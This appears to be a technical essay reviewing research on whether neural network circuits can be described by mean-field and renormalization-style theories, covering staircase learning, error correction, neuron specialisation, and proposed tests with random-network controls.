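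$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}\propto 1,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}\propto w_1,\qquad \frac{dw_3}{dt}\propto w_1w_2 .$$

Each weight can start growing once the ones before it have. For $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, each of the three weights changes at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If the weights start at 0.01, that product is 0.0001, so they hardly change at first.

Abbe and colleagues give a general condition, the merged-staircase property. A function has this property if its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new bit. For example, $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has it because the last term introduces no new bits, but $x_1+x_1x_2+x_3x_4$ lacks it because $x_3x_4$ introduces two. The condition is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to $d$, and it is also sufficient apart from rare exceptions such as certain symmetric functions.

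In 2023 the same researchers extended the idea to functions whose terms can introduce several new bits at once. A function's leap is the smallest number $k$ such that its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most $k$ new bits. They conjectured that the number of training steps grows roughly as $d^{\max(k,2)}$, where $d$ is the number of input bits. With 100 bits and ignoring constants, a staircase would take 10,000 steps, $x_1x_2x_3$ a million, and a parity of ten bits $10^{20}$.

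Staircases complicate the claim that circuits are otherwise independent. Whether a network contains a circuit for $x_1x_2x_3$ can depend on whether its task also includes the term $x_1$. A theorist who trained a network on $x_1x_2x_3$ alone would wrongly predict that no such circuit forms. In Bayesian learning, the characteristic data size $D_0$ of a task depends only on that task, but under gradient descent it would also depend on the other tasks the network learns.

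In a two-layer network, learning the easier part first helps because neurons that have already turned towards $x_1$ are well placed to pick up $x_2$. The later circuit inherits its weights from the earlier one, but no hidden neuron takes another's output as input. This counts as hierarchy under the conjecture only if hierarchy includes the order in which a network learns things. The finished circuits might still be independent, since the theorem concerns how they form. The theorem also assumes uniformly random bits and training that uses each example only once, so it doesn't show how often language models learn this way.

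### Averaging out the details

A researcher would like to describe one level of a deep hierarchy without tracking everything below it. Physicists do this with renormalization, averaging out a system's finest details and then describing what remains in the same terms as before.

A row of tiny magnets shows how it works. Each magnet points up or down, $s_i=\pm1$, and tends to agree with its neighbours, so that an arrangement has a probability proportional to $\exp(K\sum_i s_is_{i+1})$. The coupling $K$ measures how strong this tendency is. Now remove every second magnet by summing over its two possible states. The remaining magnets form a row of the same kind, with a weaker coupling $K'$ given by

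$$\tanh K'=\tanh^2K .$$

The quantity $\tanh K$ is the correlation between neighbours. If $K=1$, this correlation starts at 0.76 and falls to 0.58, 0.34, 0.11 and 0.01 in four steps. The neighbours that remain were 16 places apart in the original row and are almost independent.

By contrast, the effective strength of a weak magnetic field that pulls every magnet upwards grows about sevenfold over the same four steps, because the field also acts on each remaining magnet through the neighbours that the calculation has removed. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under this procedure and irrelevant if it shrinks. They eventually need only the field to predict how the row behaves on a large scale.

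### What the 2026 agenda proposes

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want a comparable procedure for neural networks. Vaintrob is one of the authors. The procedure would need three things:

- A scale, which orders the network's features from coarse to fine, with a cutoff below which the description ignores them.
- A criterion of relevance, which ranks features by how much they contribute to some behaviour that the researcher has chosen to measure.
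- A bound on what the discarded features can do.

If $c$ stands for the features that the description keeps, $r$ and $r'$ for any two settings of the discarded ones, and $X$ for the measured behaviour, the strictest form of the bound is

$$|X(c,r)-X(c,r')|\le\epsilon .$$

Physicists call this property separation of scales. Greenspan and colleagues consider a probabilistic version, which would allow rare exceptions, more realistic.

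How specific a feature needs to be depends on the behaviour being explained. A sparse autoencoder with a small dictionary may find one feature for scientists, while one with a larger dictionary may find separate features for Einstein and Turing. The scientist feature might be enough to predict that a text will mention a laboratory, but not where the scientist was born.

Separation of scales would give the conjecture a precise definition of hierarchy. A circuit at one level would depend on the levels below only through a few coarse quantities, much as neurons in the mean-field limit depend on one another only through their background. Researchers could test this by disturbing the details of a lower circuit that those quantities leave out and checking whether the circuits above it change.

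The agenda is so far a plan, supported by a survey of existing work rather than a new theorem or experiment. Its clearest example is the diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. The model determines the overall composition at high noise levels and the textures at low ones, so the noise level acts as a scale. The authors say that even here the parallel with physics may be neither complete nor exact. They plan to build a toy model of renormalization and a general-purpose tool for real networks in future work, and they don't claim that networks are renormalizable in the physicist's strict sense.

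The agenda names several ways such a scheme could fail. The most awkward is the "dangerously irrelevant" feature, which shrinks as the description becomes coarser but still decisively affects large-scale behaviour. This matters for circuits because the frozen noise in crowded layers can look negligible when averaged over many features and still persist between two particular ones.

### Networks have no obvious ruler

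Each magnet in the row has neighbours, which makes clear which details to average first. Neurons in a fully connected layer have no such neighbours, because each one takes input from the whole previous layer, and reordering them doesn't change the network's output as long as their weights move with them. A critic can therefore object that "coarse" and "fine" have no agreed meaning in a network, so there is nothing to renormalize.

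Greenspan and colleagues accept that nobody has yet identified the right scale, but they argue that a trained network has scales of its own, which researchers must discover and justify. Their candidates include the noise level in a diffusion model, the length of text over which a pattern extends, and the strength of the directions in a layer's kernel. Closeness could also mean neighbouring words in a text or similar responses in a layer. The network's width is not a candidate because it helps determine what kind of structure forms but does not order that structure from coarse to fine. They add that physics allows some freedom in such choices, because many different ways of averaging lead to the same large-scale theory.

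This last argument is weaker than it sounds. Different methods agree in physics because the systems approach common end points as the description becomes coarser, and the authors concede that networks might have none. Their examples also show that a choice can go wrong even where distance is obvious. Removing magnets one by one from a two-dimensional grid, instead of a row, gives an exact description that is no simpler than the original, because distant magnets now interact directly. The rest of the reply is reasonable as a research strategy, but it answers the objection only if someone finds a scale for which the bound holds.

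### Small errors in deep networks

A hierarchy with many levels also needs many layers. The mathematics behind the conjecture is weakest for deep networks, because the bounds in Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem are polynomials whose exponents grow with the number of layers.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that shrinking a wide network to $m$ neurons per layer introduces an error of $1/\sqrt m$ in each layer, and that each layer multiplies the error it receives by a factor $A$. After $L$ layers, the total error is at most

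$$\frac{1+A+A^2+\dots+A^{L-1}}{\sqrt m}.$$

To keep this below 0.01, each layer needs the following number of neurons:

| Factor per layer | 2 layers | 10 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90,000 | 10 billion | $10^{34}$ |
| 1 | 40,000 | 1 million | 25 million |
| ½ | 22,500 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

If errors double in each layer, a deep network becomes impossible to shrink. If they halve, depth makes almost no difference.

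In Vaintrob and Hänni's proof, the factor by which a layer multiplies an error depends on how strongly its weights can amplify a disturbance and how steep its activation function is. They can show only that this factor is at most polynomial in the number of input bits $d$. If it were as large as $d$, $L$ layers would multiply an error by $d^L$, which is $10^{20}$ for 100 bits and ten layers. Vaintrob thinks the bounds may be practical for two or three layers but are only of theoretical interest for deep networks.

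The difficulty is mainly in subsampling. Errors also multiply in cloning, but making the weights $10^{20}$ times more precise there takes only about 46 nats per quantity that must be precise.

The bounds are upper limits on what a network could need, so they don't show that trained networks amplify errors this much. But they give the conjecture no useful guarantee for circuits that take many steps, and a hierarchy is made of such circuits.

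### Cleaning up between layers

Vaintrob and Hänni hope to remove the dependence on depth by considering only networks that correct errors along the way. In digital electronics, for example, a wire carries a voltage that stands for 0 or 1, and each component restores a slightly wrong voltage to the correct level before passing it on.

A neuron can correct errors in the same way. Suppose its value should be 0 or 1, and each layer replaces a value $u$ by $2u-0.5$, cut off below 0 and above 1. Then 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes 1, and any error of up to 0.25 disappears. Errors near the midpoint still grow. Values of 0.49 and 0.51 become 0.48 and 0.52 after one layer, and 0 and 1 after six. Error correction thus moves the amplification to the boundary between 0 and 1, where ideally no input falls.

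Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq's construction for packing many circuits into one network already relies on this kind of correction to limit interference. Vaintrob believes the theorem's exponents would not depend on depth if the inputs were clearly distinct from one another, as strings of bits or text are, because the network could then treat small deviations from them as errors. He and Hänni are working on a proof.

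Such a theorem would apply only to networks that satisfy the condition, so it matters whether learning favours them. *Simple versus Short* argues that Bayesian learning can, using the example of a program whose symbols the computer sometimes misreads. If a program relies on a single reading and misreadings have probability $q$, it fails with probability $q$. If it takes the majority of three readings, it fails with probability about $3q^2$. To fail less than once in 10,000 runs, the first program needs $q$ below 0.0001, while the second needs $q$ below about 0.0058. Many more settings near the second program therefore work well, so the posterior gives it more weight, other things being equal. But this example concerns programs for an idealised computer, and the post notes that nobody knows whether neural network training also favours such solutions.

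### Plateaus in language models

If networks correct errors in this way, small disturbances should have little effect on later layers until they reach a boundary, where the effect should suddenly become large. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) derived this prediction from the theory of superposition and looked for plateaus, the ranges where disturbances have little effect, in the language model GPT-2. In *Characterizing stable regions* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found that stable regions emerge during training and become more sharply defined as training continues or models get larger. Inputs with similar meanings tended to lie in the same region. Their preliminary experiments in *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024) covered models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

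In *Activation plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim took pairs of texts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and gradually changed the activations of one into those of the other in an early layer of GPT-2 Large. For some pairs, the output stayed close to that of the first text for much of the way, switched abruptly, and then stayed close to that of the second. Each further layer made these plateaus flatter and the switch sharper, as in the example with $2u-0.5$.

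Freezing the model's attention components at their average activity made little difference, while doing the same to the fully connected components removed the plateaus. This fits the proposed repair, since fully connected layers are the kind the theorem covers. But for other pairs of texts, the output changed steadily from one to the other, with no plateau.

A plateau alone is also weak evidence of error correction, because any model that gives similar answers to similar texts will tolerate small disturbances, whether or not its circuits interfere with one another. A layer that removes interference should suppress arbitrary disturbances more than changes along the directions of real features, which carry information.

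Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim developed a test for this difference. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) compares a push along one candidate feature with a push along an equal mixture of two. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the sizes of the push along the two directions, scaled so that a push of 1 along either direction alone just leaves the plateau. The experiment fits the edge of the plateau with the curve

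$$|u_1|^p+|u_2|^p=1 .$$

If $p=2$, the effect of a push depends only on its overall size. If $p>2$, a push along a mixture of features has to be larger than a push along a single feature to have the same effect, by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$ for an equal mixture of two features.

The researchers obtained some candidate features by comparing matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The average $p$ was 2.42 for these features, 2.28 for features from a sparse autoencoder, and 2.03 for random directions. Differences between randomly paired activations, which resemble the matched differences in everything but meaning, had an average of 2.05. The result for matched sentences held in six models, so the models do seem to process these directions differently from others.

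The effect is small, however. At $p=2.42$, an equal mixture has to go only about 6 per cent further than a pure feature, compared with 41 per cent if the two features had completely separate thresholds. A high $p$ is also not enough to identify a feature, because a search for the directions with the highest $p$ found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

An earlier paper, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), built artificial activations by combining features from a sparse autoencoder and found that they lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. This also casts doubt on the idea that each layer simply restores every feature to its proper value, because a realistic combination of features should then have had a plateau too. Either the autoencoder's features are not the ones the layers restore, or the restoration depends on relationships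 between features that the artificial combinations did not reproduce.

Correcting values towards 0 or 1 also suits only some circuits. A logic gate has two valid outputs that are far apart. The circuit for modular addition passes on cosines, which take many closely spaced values, so rounding them to 0 or 1 would destroy the answer. It limits error by averaging over many neurons and several frequencies. A version of the theorem that relied on error correction might therefore cover deep logical circuits well but leave out deep circuits that compute with graded quantities.

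## Circuits that depend on single neurons, and circuits in two regimes at once

Averages over neurons are reliable only if many neurons contribute to the same computation. Some circuits seem to depend on one neuron or a handful, which is called specialisation. The claim of effectively infinite width is false as stated for these circuits.

Suppose that a layer of 100 neurons needs exactly one detector for some feature. The neurons are interchangeable before training, so each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming the detector. The infinite-width description treats neurons as independent draws from one distribution, which would produce no detector in 37 per cent of cases and two or more in 26 per cent. A trained network would have one, because once a neuron detects the feature, the remaining error no longer trains the others to detect it. If a layer of 10,000 neurons needed 100 detectors, independent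 draws would produce 100, give or take 10, and the discrepancy would matter much less.

### Single neurons that matter in trained networks

A classic example is the car detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied. A single neuron detects cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. So a feature can depend on one neuron in one layer and on many in the next.

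In language models, the arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found belonged to individual neurons. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) give more drastic evidence in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They looked for the smallest set of units whose removal ruins a model. They ranked units by how strongly noise in the input changed their values, then set the top-ranked ones to zero, one after another, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, removing between 3 and 45 units was enough. Removing seven from Llama-3.3-70B raised its perplexity to 3.9 million, from 5.4, and reduced its scores on seven benchmarks to zero.

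However, most of these units are outputs of the "down projection", the step that writes the combined result of a hidden layer into the vector passed between layers, rather than hidden neurons. Hidden neurons mattered much less. Removing the ten highest-ranked hidden neurons raised the perplexity of one small Llama model from 13 to 17, and that of another from 18 to 74. Removing the critical units also damaged every ability at once, so they probably carry something that all circuits need.

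In two of the models, Qin and colleagues removed every possible subset of the four critical units. Removing any three left the perplexity at 30 or below, while removing all four raised it to 390,000 in one model and 1.6 million in the other. Any one of the four can therefore keep the model working, but this is far too little redundancy for a theory based on averages. The experiment is strong evidence that a few units can be indispensable, but it provides little evidence about whether circuits for particular tasks depend on single neurons.

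### Three patterns and their costs

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, give a way to estimate when specialisation should occur in a Bayesian network. They consider three things a hidden neuron can do:

- It can keep its prior distribution, as in the lazy limit. This is the Gaussian-process pattern.
- Its responses can stay Gaussian with a mean of zero, while their variance along one feature becomes $D$ times larger.
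- Its response along one feature can settle at a fixed value other than zero, while its other responses stay random. This is specialisation.

Rubin and colleagues call this behaviour "specialisation" whether few or many neurons show it, but it is a problem for the infinite-width description only when few do.

To choose among the patterns, Rubin and colleagues estimate an energy, which is the negative log-probability, under the prior, that a random network's output lines up with the target. The number of training examples required grows in proportion to this energy, as in Buzaglo and colleagues' analysis. Because the exact energy is usually too hard to compute, Rubin and colleagues work out how much each pattern reduces the log-probability and choose the one that reduces it least.

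Take a network with $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $N$ neurons, a bounded activation function and lazy scaling. The target is the cubic function $t^3-3t$, where $t$ is the input's component along an unknown direction. Under the prior, each input weight has variance $1/d$, so aligning one neuron with that direction costs about $d/2$ nats. If $M$ aligned neurons share the output, each needs a readout weight of about $1/M$. These weights have variance $1/N$, so together they cost about $N/2M$ nats. Leaving out constant factors, the total is

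$$dM+\frac NM .$$

The table compares this with the other two patterns for 40 inputs and 4,000 neurons.

| Pattern | Energy | Best setting | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Gaussian process | $d^3$ | none | 64,000 |
| One feature amplified | $ND+(d/D)^3$ | $D=2$ | 16,000 |
| Specialisation | $dM+N/M$ | $M=10$ | 800 |

Specialisation is by far the most efficient. With fewer than ten aligned neurons, the readout weights would have to be larger. Aligning more than ten would allow smaller readout weights, but not by enough to make up for aligning the extra neurons. The lazy pattern becomes more efficient only when $N$ exceeds about $d^5$, or 100 million neurons here.

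### Predicted and measured scaling

The best number of specialised neurons is $\sqrt{N/d}$, which gives an energy proportional to $\sqrt{Nd}$. If the width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, the data needed should grow like $d$, compared with $d^3$ for the lazy pattern. Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 300 networks and found that the threshold did grow in proportion to $d$. When they fixed $d$ at 40 and widened the hidden layer, the number of specialised neurons grew like $\sqrt N$, as predicted.

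They also tested an attention layer on a cubic target. If $L$ is the length of the text and $d$ the number of entries in each word's vector, the lazy pattern needs an amount of data proportional to $Ld^3$, while specialisation needs only an amount proportional to $\sqrt{Ld^3}$. In experiments with lengths up to 720 and two values of $d$, the learning curves coincided when the researchers divided the amount of data by $\sqrt{Ld^3}$. This agreement is impressive for a pen-and-paper method, but the method predicts only how quantities scale, and researchers can use it only to choose among patterns they propose.

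Redundancy grows slowly with width, which is a problem for the conjecture. The network would have to be 10,000 times as wide as its input to have 100 neurons for the feature. The hidden layers of transformers are typically about four times as wide as their input vectors. If the formula applied to them, which no one has shown, a feature would have about two neurons.

Under mean-field scaling, the energy of specialisation becomes $dM+N^2/M$. The best number of specialised neurons rises to $N/\sqrt d$, or about 630 of the 4,000 in the example, which is plenty to average over. If emergent regularization makes circuits in lazy networks behave as they would under mean-field scaling, it could give them the redundancy that the conjecture requires. But Rubin and colleagues caution that overfitting can make their estimate uninformative with this scaling.

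A bounded activation function limits how much one neuron can contribute, but a neuron with the ReLU function, which passes positive inputs on unchanged, can respond as strongly as its weights allow. One ReLU neuron of strength $(N/d)^{1/4}$ has the same energy as $\sqrt{N/d}$ neurons of ordinary strength, so the estimate doesn't determine which solution a network learns. When Rubin and colleagues trained ReLU networks on the parity of two bits, the networks learned the solution with a few strong neurons. As the layer widened, these neurons became stronger instead of more numerous.

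This weakens Vaintrob's argument that restricting his theorem to bounded functions is largely cosmetic. Clipping the activation function may hardly affect how well a network performs, but it can change whether one neuron or many carry a feature.

### Why one neuron wins

The training equations are the same for every neuron in a layer, but in a specialised solution some neurons behave differently from the rest. Physicists call this symmetry breaking. Averages describe it poorly because small differences at the start of training can determine the outcome.

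Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved a simple version in 2013, for deep networks without nonlinear functions. With two layers of weights and a suitable unit of time, the strength $c$ with which the network has learned a pattern changes according to

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=2c\,(s-c),$$

where $s$ is the pattern's full strength. At $c=0$ nothing happens, but the slightest positive value grows, slowly at first and then quickly, until $c$ reaches $s$. The time this takes is about $\ln(s/c_0)/2s$, so it depends on the accidental starting value $c_0$. An average over many networks would show a gradual rise, although each network makes a fairly sudden change at its own time.

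In a network without nonlinear functions, neurons that learn the same pattern can keep their relative sizes, so they go on sharing the job. A cubic target is different. Suppose that each neuron has one input weight $w$ and one readout weight $a$, and contributes $aw^3$ to the output. If $\Delta$ is the network's remaining error, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\Delta w^3,\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=3\Delta\,a\,w^2 .$$

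If the weights start with $w=\sqrt3\,a$, they keep that ratio, and $1/w^2$ falls at the same rate for every neuron. Suppose one neuron starts at $w=0.11$ and another at $w=0.10$. When the first reaches $w=1$, its $1/w^2$ has fallen from 82.6 to 1. The other's has fallen by the same amount, from 100 to 18.4, so its $w$ is 0.23. A neuron's contribution scales as $w^4$, so the first neuron's 10 per cent head start in $w$ has become a lead of more than 300 to 1 in contribution. If the first neuron's contribution then removes the error, the other stops growing.

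An extremely wide layer would have many neurons close to the leading one, all sharing the computation, but a layer of ordinary width may have none. The theorist then needs separate equations for the leading neuron, with the others as its background. Vaintrob expects exact predictions for such circuits to require this separate treatment. He compares these circuits to instantons, which are localised solutions that physicists miss if they consider only small deviations from an average state.

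### Adding specialisation to mean-field theory

One way to account for specialisation is to give the background more variables. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained 512 ReLU neurons on the parity of four bits out of 35, using gradient descent with weight penalties and added noise. Only nine neurons aligned strongly with the target. An ordinary mean-field theory predicted roughly when learning would begin, but after that its predicted error fell much more slowly than the network's. The theory gives every neuron the same distribution and the same moderate pull, whereas the network's best-aligned neurons received larger updates and reduced the error that would have driven the other neurons' updates.

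The researchers repaired the theory by giving each of the 35 inputs its own adjustable weight penalty. If the weights on an input grow, the penalty on them falls, so they grow further. The neurons are still independent given the background, which now includes the 35 penalties. The repaired theory closely matched the trained networks' errors across a range of data sizes and noise levels. Göring and colleagues also analysed how much noise the network can tolerate and still learn the parity of $k$ bits out of $d$. In the ordinary theory, the tolerable noise variance shrinks like $1/\sqrt{dk}$. In the repaired theory, it shrinks only like $1/\sqrt k$, provided the weights on the relevant bits are already slightly larger than the rest.

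This is good evidence that a mean-field theory can describe a network in which 2 per cent of the neurons do most of the computation. But the theory uses adjustable penalties that the real network does not have. These stand in for interactions between neurons that the theory leaves out, and they suit a task in which only a few inputs matter. A circuit in a crowded language model may read a feature that is spread over every entry of a vector. The theory would then need penalties for directions that nobody knows in advance.

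Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, still apply the mathematics of large numbers, but to something other than copies of neurons. They study how well an ideal Bayesian learner can recover a "teacher" network from noisy examples of its outputs. The teacher has one hidden layer whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$. Each of its neurons detects a different feature, and the learner uses one neuron for each feature, so there is no redundancy.

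Let $v_i$ be the readout weight of feature $i$, $n$ the number of examples, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the answers and $\varepsilon$ the learner's own error. The learner can recover the feature only if

$$\frac{n}{d}\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}>\lambda ,$$

where $\lambda$ depends only on the activation function. Below this threshold, the learner's best estimate of the feature is no better than chance. Above it, the accuracy jumps to a substantial value. As the data increase, the features become learnable one at a time, the strongest first. If $v_i$ is proportional to $1/i$, quadrupling the data roughly doubles the number of learnable features, until the learner has them all.

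The other features affect this condition only by adding noise, through $\varepsilon$. So circuits that each depend on one neuron can still be nearly independent, interacting only through $\varepsilon$. In this model, interaction between circuits is limited, as the conjecture claims, but the circuits do not have effectively infinite width. Averages remain reliable because each neuron has many input weights and no single feature contributes much of the noise.

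Nguyen and Barbier also study teachers with two hidden layers. The learner recovers nothing about these teachers until the number of examples is on the order of $d$ times the first layer's width. At that point the whole first layer and the strongest features of the second become learnable in a single jump. A two-step circuit can therefore appear all at once, which would make its parts hard to study separately during training.

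The derivation is heuristic, and the sharp jumps it predicts occur for activation functions such as tanh but not for ReLU. The simulations started with the teacher's learnable features already in place, so they confirm how accurately a learner would estimate those features but don't show that it would find them. In a separate test with ordinary gradient training, the error followed the predicted scaling laws, but the network missed about 5 per cent of the features, all among the weakest, even with abundant data.

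Both theories suggest that networks can still be described statistically despite specialisation. The conjecture was appealing partly because every circuit would have the same kind of description at any width, and these theories lose that uniformity. They also cover only shallow networks with simple, known targets.

### Lazy and learned directions in one circuit

Another objection to the conjecture is that mean-field and lazy behaviour can occur together and influence each other. Vaintrob suggested that, once a theory accounts for shared resources, some circuits behave as in the mean-field limit and others as in the lazy limit. Because of this overlap, he calls his own division a false dichotomy.

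The example with 4,000 neurons shows how. Ten have specialised on the hidden direction and the other 3,990 still follow the prior. The layer's kernel is then approximately

$$K(x,x')\approx K_0(x,x')+\frac{M}{N}\,\varphi(t)\,\varphi(t'),$$

where $K_0$ is the lazy kernel and $t$ and $t'$ are the two inputs' components along the hidden direction. The added term has a strength of 10/4,000, or 0.0025, which is tiny compared with the whole kernel. But the lazy kernel expresses any one cubic pattern with a strength of only about 1/64,000. Along the pattern that matters, the learned term is about 160 times stronger, while in nearly all other directions the layer is as lazy as before.

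If the target also contained a simple linear function of all the inputs, the lazy directions could learn that part while the specialised neurons learned the cubic one. Neither calculation would be complete alone, because the error left by the lazy directions drives the specialised neurons, and the lazy directions fit whatever the specialised neurons miss.

Whole layers can differ in the same way. Rubin and colleagues studied the cubic target in networks with two hidden layers, of widths $N_1$ and $N_2$. In one solution, a few neurons in the first layer specialise on the hidden direction, while all the neurons in the second shift slightly towards the finished answer. The energy of this solution is proportional to $(N_1N_2d)^{1/3}$. In the other solution, the first layer stays lazy and a few neurons in the second layer specialise on the direction, and the energy is proportional to $\sqrt{N_2d}$.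 Only the first energy grows with $N_1$, so widening the first layer should eventually make the network switch to the second solution.

Experiments with ten inputs and ten neurons in the second layer showed this switch. As the first layer widened, its number of specialised neurons grew like $N_1^{1/3}$, as predicted, until neurons in the second layer specialised instead and the first layer became lazy. The target and the amount of data stayed the same. Whether a part of a circuit is lazy can therefore depend on the width of the surrounding network, which is awkward for a conjecture meant to describe each circuit independently of width.

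### When neurons come in pairs

Some networks may need a theory that treats neurons two at a time. In the main denoising experiment, Vaintrob could treat each plotted point, which represents one neuron's two weights, separately. When he repeated the task with a more conventional loss and the GELU activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, the points again formed clusters, but those in a small cluster at the lower left were correlated with those in a large cloud at the upper right. To describe them, he needed the four weights of two neurons together, so the true clusters were four-dimensional. Physicists would call this a two-particle mean-field theory, in which the two neurons within a pair depend on each other but the pairs are independent given the background.

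A simpler task shows why such a link could be useful. GELU treats positive and negative inputs differently, but for any $x$

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x)-\mathrm{GELU}(-x)=x ,$$

so two neurons with opposite weights can copy a number exactly. Ten such pairs, each contributing a tenth, also copy it exactly. If the network drew the two types independently, it might get 13 of one and 8 of the other. It would then turn 1 into 1.22 and $-1$ into $-0.88$. With millions of neurons the two numbers would nearly balance anyway, and a theory of single neurons would be enough. With a few neurons per feature, the pairing makes a clear difference.

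Vaintrob and Hänni's result that neurons become independent does not rule out such pairs in the denoising network, because it assumes that the target stays fixed as the layer widens, whereas superposition requires more features in a wider layer. Vaintrob's colleague Nischal Mainali is working on a general theory of pairs. Vaintrob calls even the two-particle description of the GELU network a heuristic approximation, since the clusters contained further structure that it did not explain. If larger groups of neurons were linked, each additional neuron would add two dimensions to the distribution that a theorist has to find, which would remove much of the advantage over studying the neurons one by one.

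## Observations that would support or refute the conjecture

The usual evidence for a circuit is that people can understand it, that a simplified version reproduces the network's activity, or that removing it makes a behaviour disappear. All three could occur even if the conjecture were false, and some occur in networks that have learned nothing. A useful test has to measure something for which the conjecture and its rivals predict different results.

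### Apparent structure in random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. In its own example, a language model with random weights appeared to represent whether a film review was positive.

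Readable features are weak evidence for the conjecture because sparse autoencoders can also find them in networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature and then used the description to predict where the feature would be active. In the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained originals. However, features in the random copies mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

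An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well without recovering most of the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. On a real language model, autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values scored about as well as fully trained ones, both for readability (0.87 against 0.90) and for editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

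If removing a circuit damages performance on a task, that does not show the circuit is specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, removing the attention heads and fully connected blocks that mattered most did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type. But with one common method of ranking these components, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

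Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied from example to example. Typically, only about 4 per cent of the neurons that mattered for one example also mattered for at least half of the others. The model may use different rules for different examples. Or, as the conjecture would suggest, many neurons may be interchangeable, and small differences may determine which rank highest.

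More elaborate causal tests have a similar weakness. One kind swaps internal values between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. The researcher must first specify where the network stores the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that a sufficiently flexible method for locating them gives over 80 per cent accuracy in networks with random weights. Several explanations can also pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found multiple circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several algorithms that matched the same network.

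### Controls

The basic control is to run the same analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Heap and colleagues matched the mean and variance of each random weight matrix to those of the trained network, so that differences in weight size could not explain the result. Twenty random networks are enough for a simple significance test, because the probability that the trained network would score higher than all of them by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. Partly trained networks are a stricter comparison.

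Researchers should also repeat the analysis with a different random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two autoencoders differing only in their seed shared about 30 per cent of their features. A count of features or jobs from a single run could therefore depend on the tool as much as on the network.

A method that finds no difference also needs a positive control, a case where a difference is known to exist. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, varying only how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions was enough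 for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. As a positive control, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and found that their method detected the difference.

### Seven tests

The tests in the table go further, because the conjecture and at least one rival predict different results.

| Test | Claim it bears on | The conjecture predicts | A rival account predicts |
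|---|---|---|---|
| Train at several widths and count jobs | Simplicity, infinite width | The same jobs, with more neurons in each | More jobs, or still one neuron per job |
| Swap neurons that share a job | Infinite width | Almost no change | Damage, because each neuron is matched to particular partners |
| Keep a random fraction of a circuit's neurons | Infinite width | A small, predictable error | The circuit often disappears |
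| Regrow single neurons against a frozen model | Infinite width | New neurons take up the existing jobs | New neurons ignore jobs that are already filled |
| Add unrelated tasks | Limited interaction | The same change as under a stronger weight penalty | No change, or one that no penalty reproduces |
| Remove two circuits together | Decomposition, limited interaction | The separate effects add up | The joint effect is much larger or smaller |
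| Predict an induction head's weights before looking | All four | The measured distribution matches | It does not match |

### Counting jobs by swapping neurons

To count jobs, researchers need to tell whether two neurons have the same job. They could divide a circuit's neurons into groups and shuffle the incoming weights among the neurons in each group, leaving the outgoing weights in place. (Moving both sets of weights together would only renumber the neurons.) The number of jobs is the smallest number of groups for which shuffling changes the circuit's output by less than a chosen tolerance.

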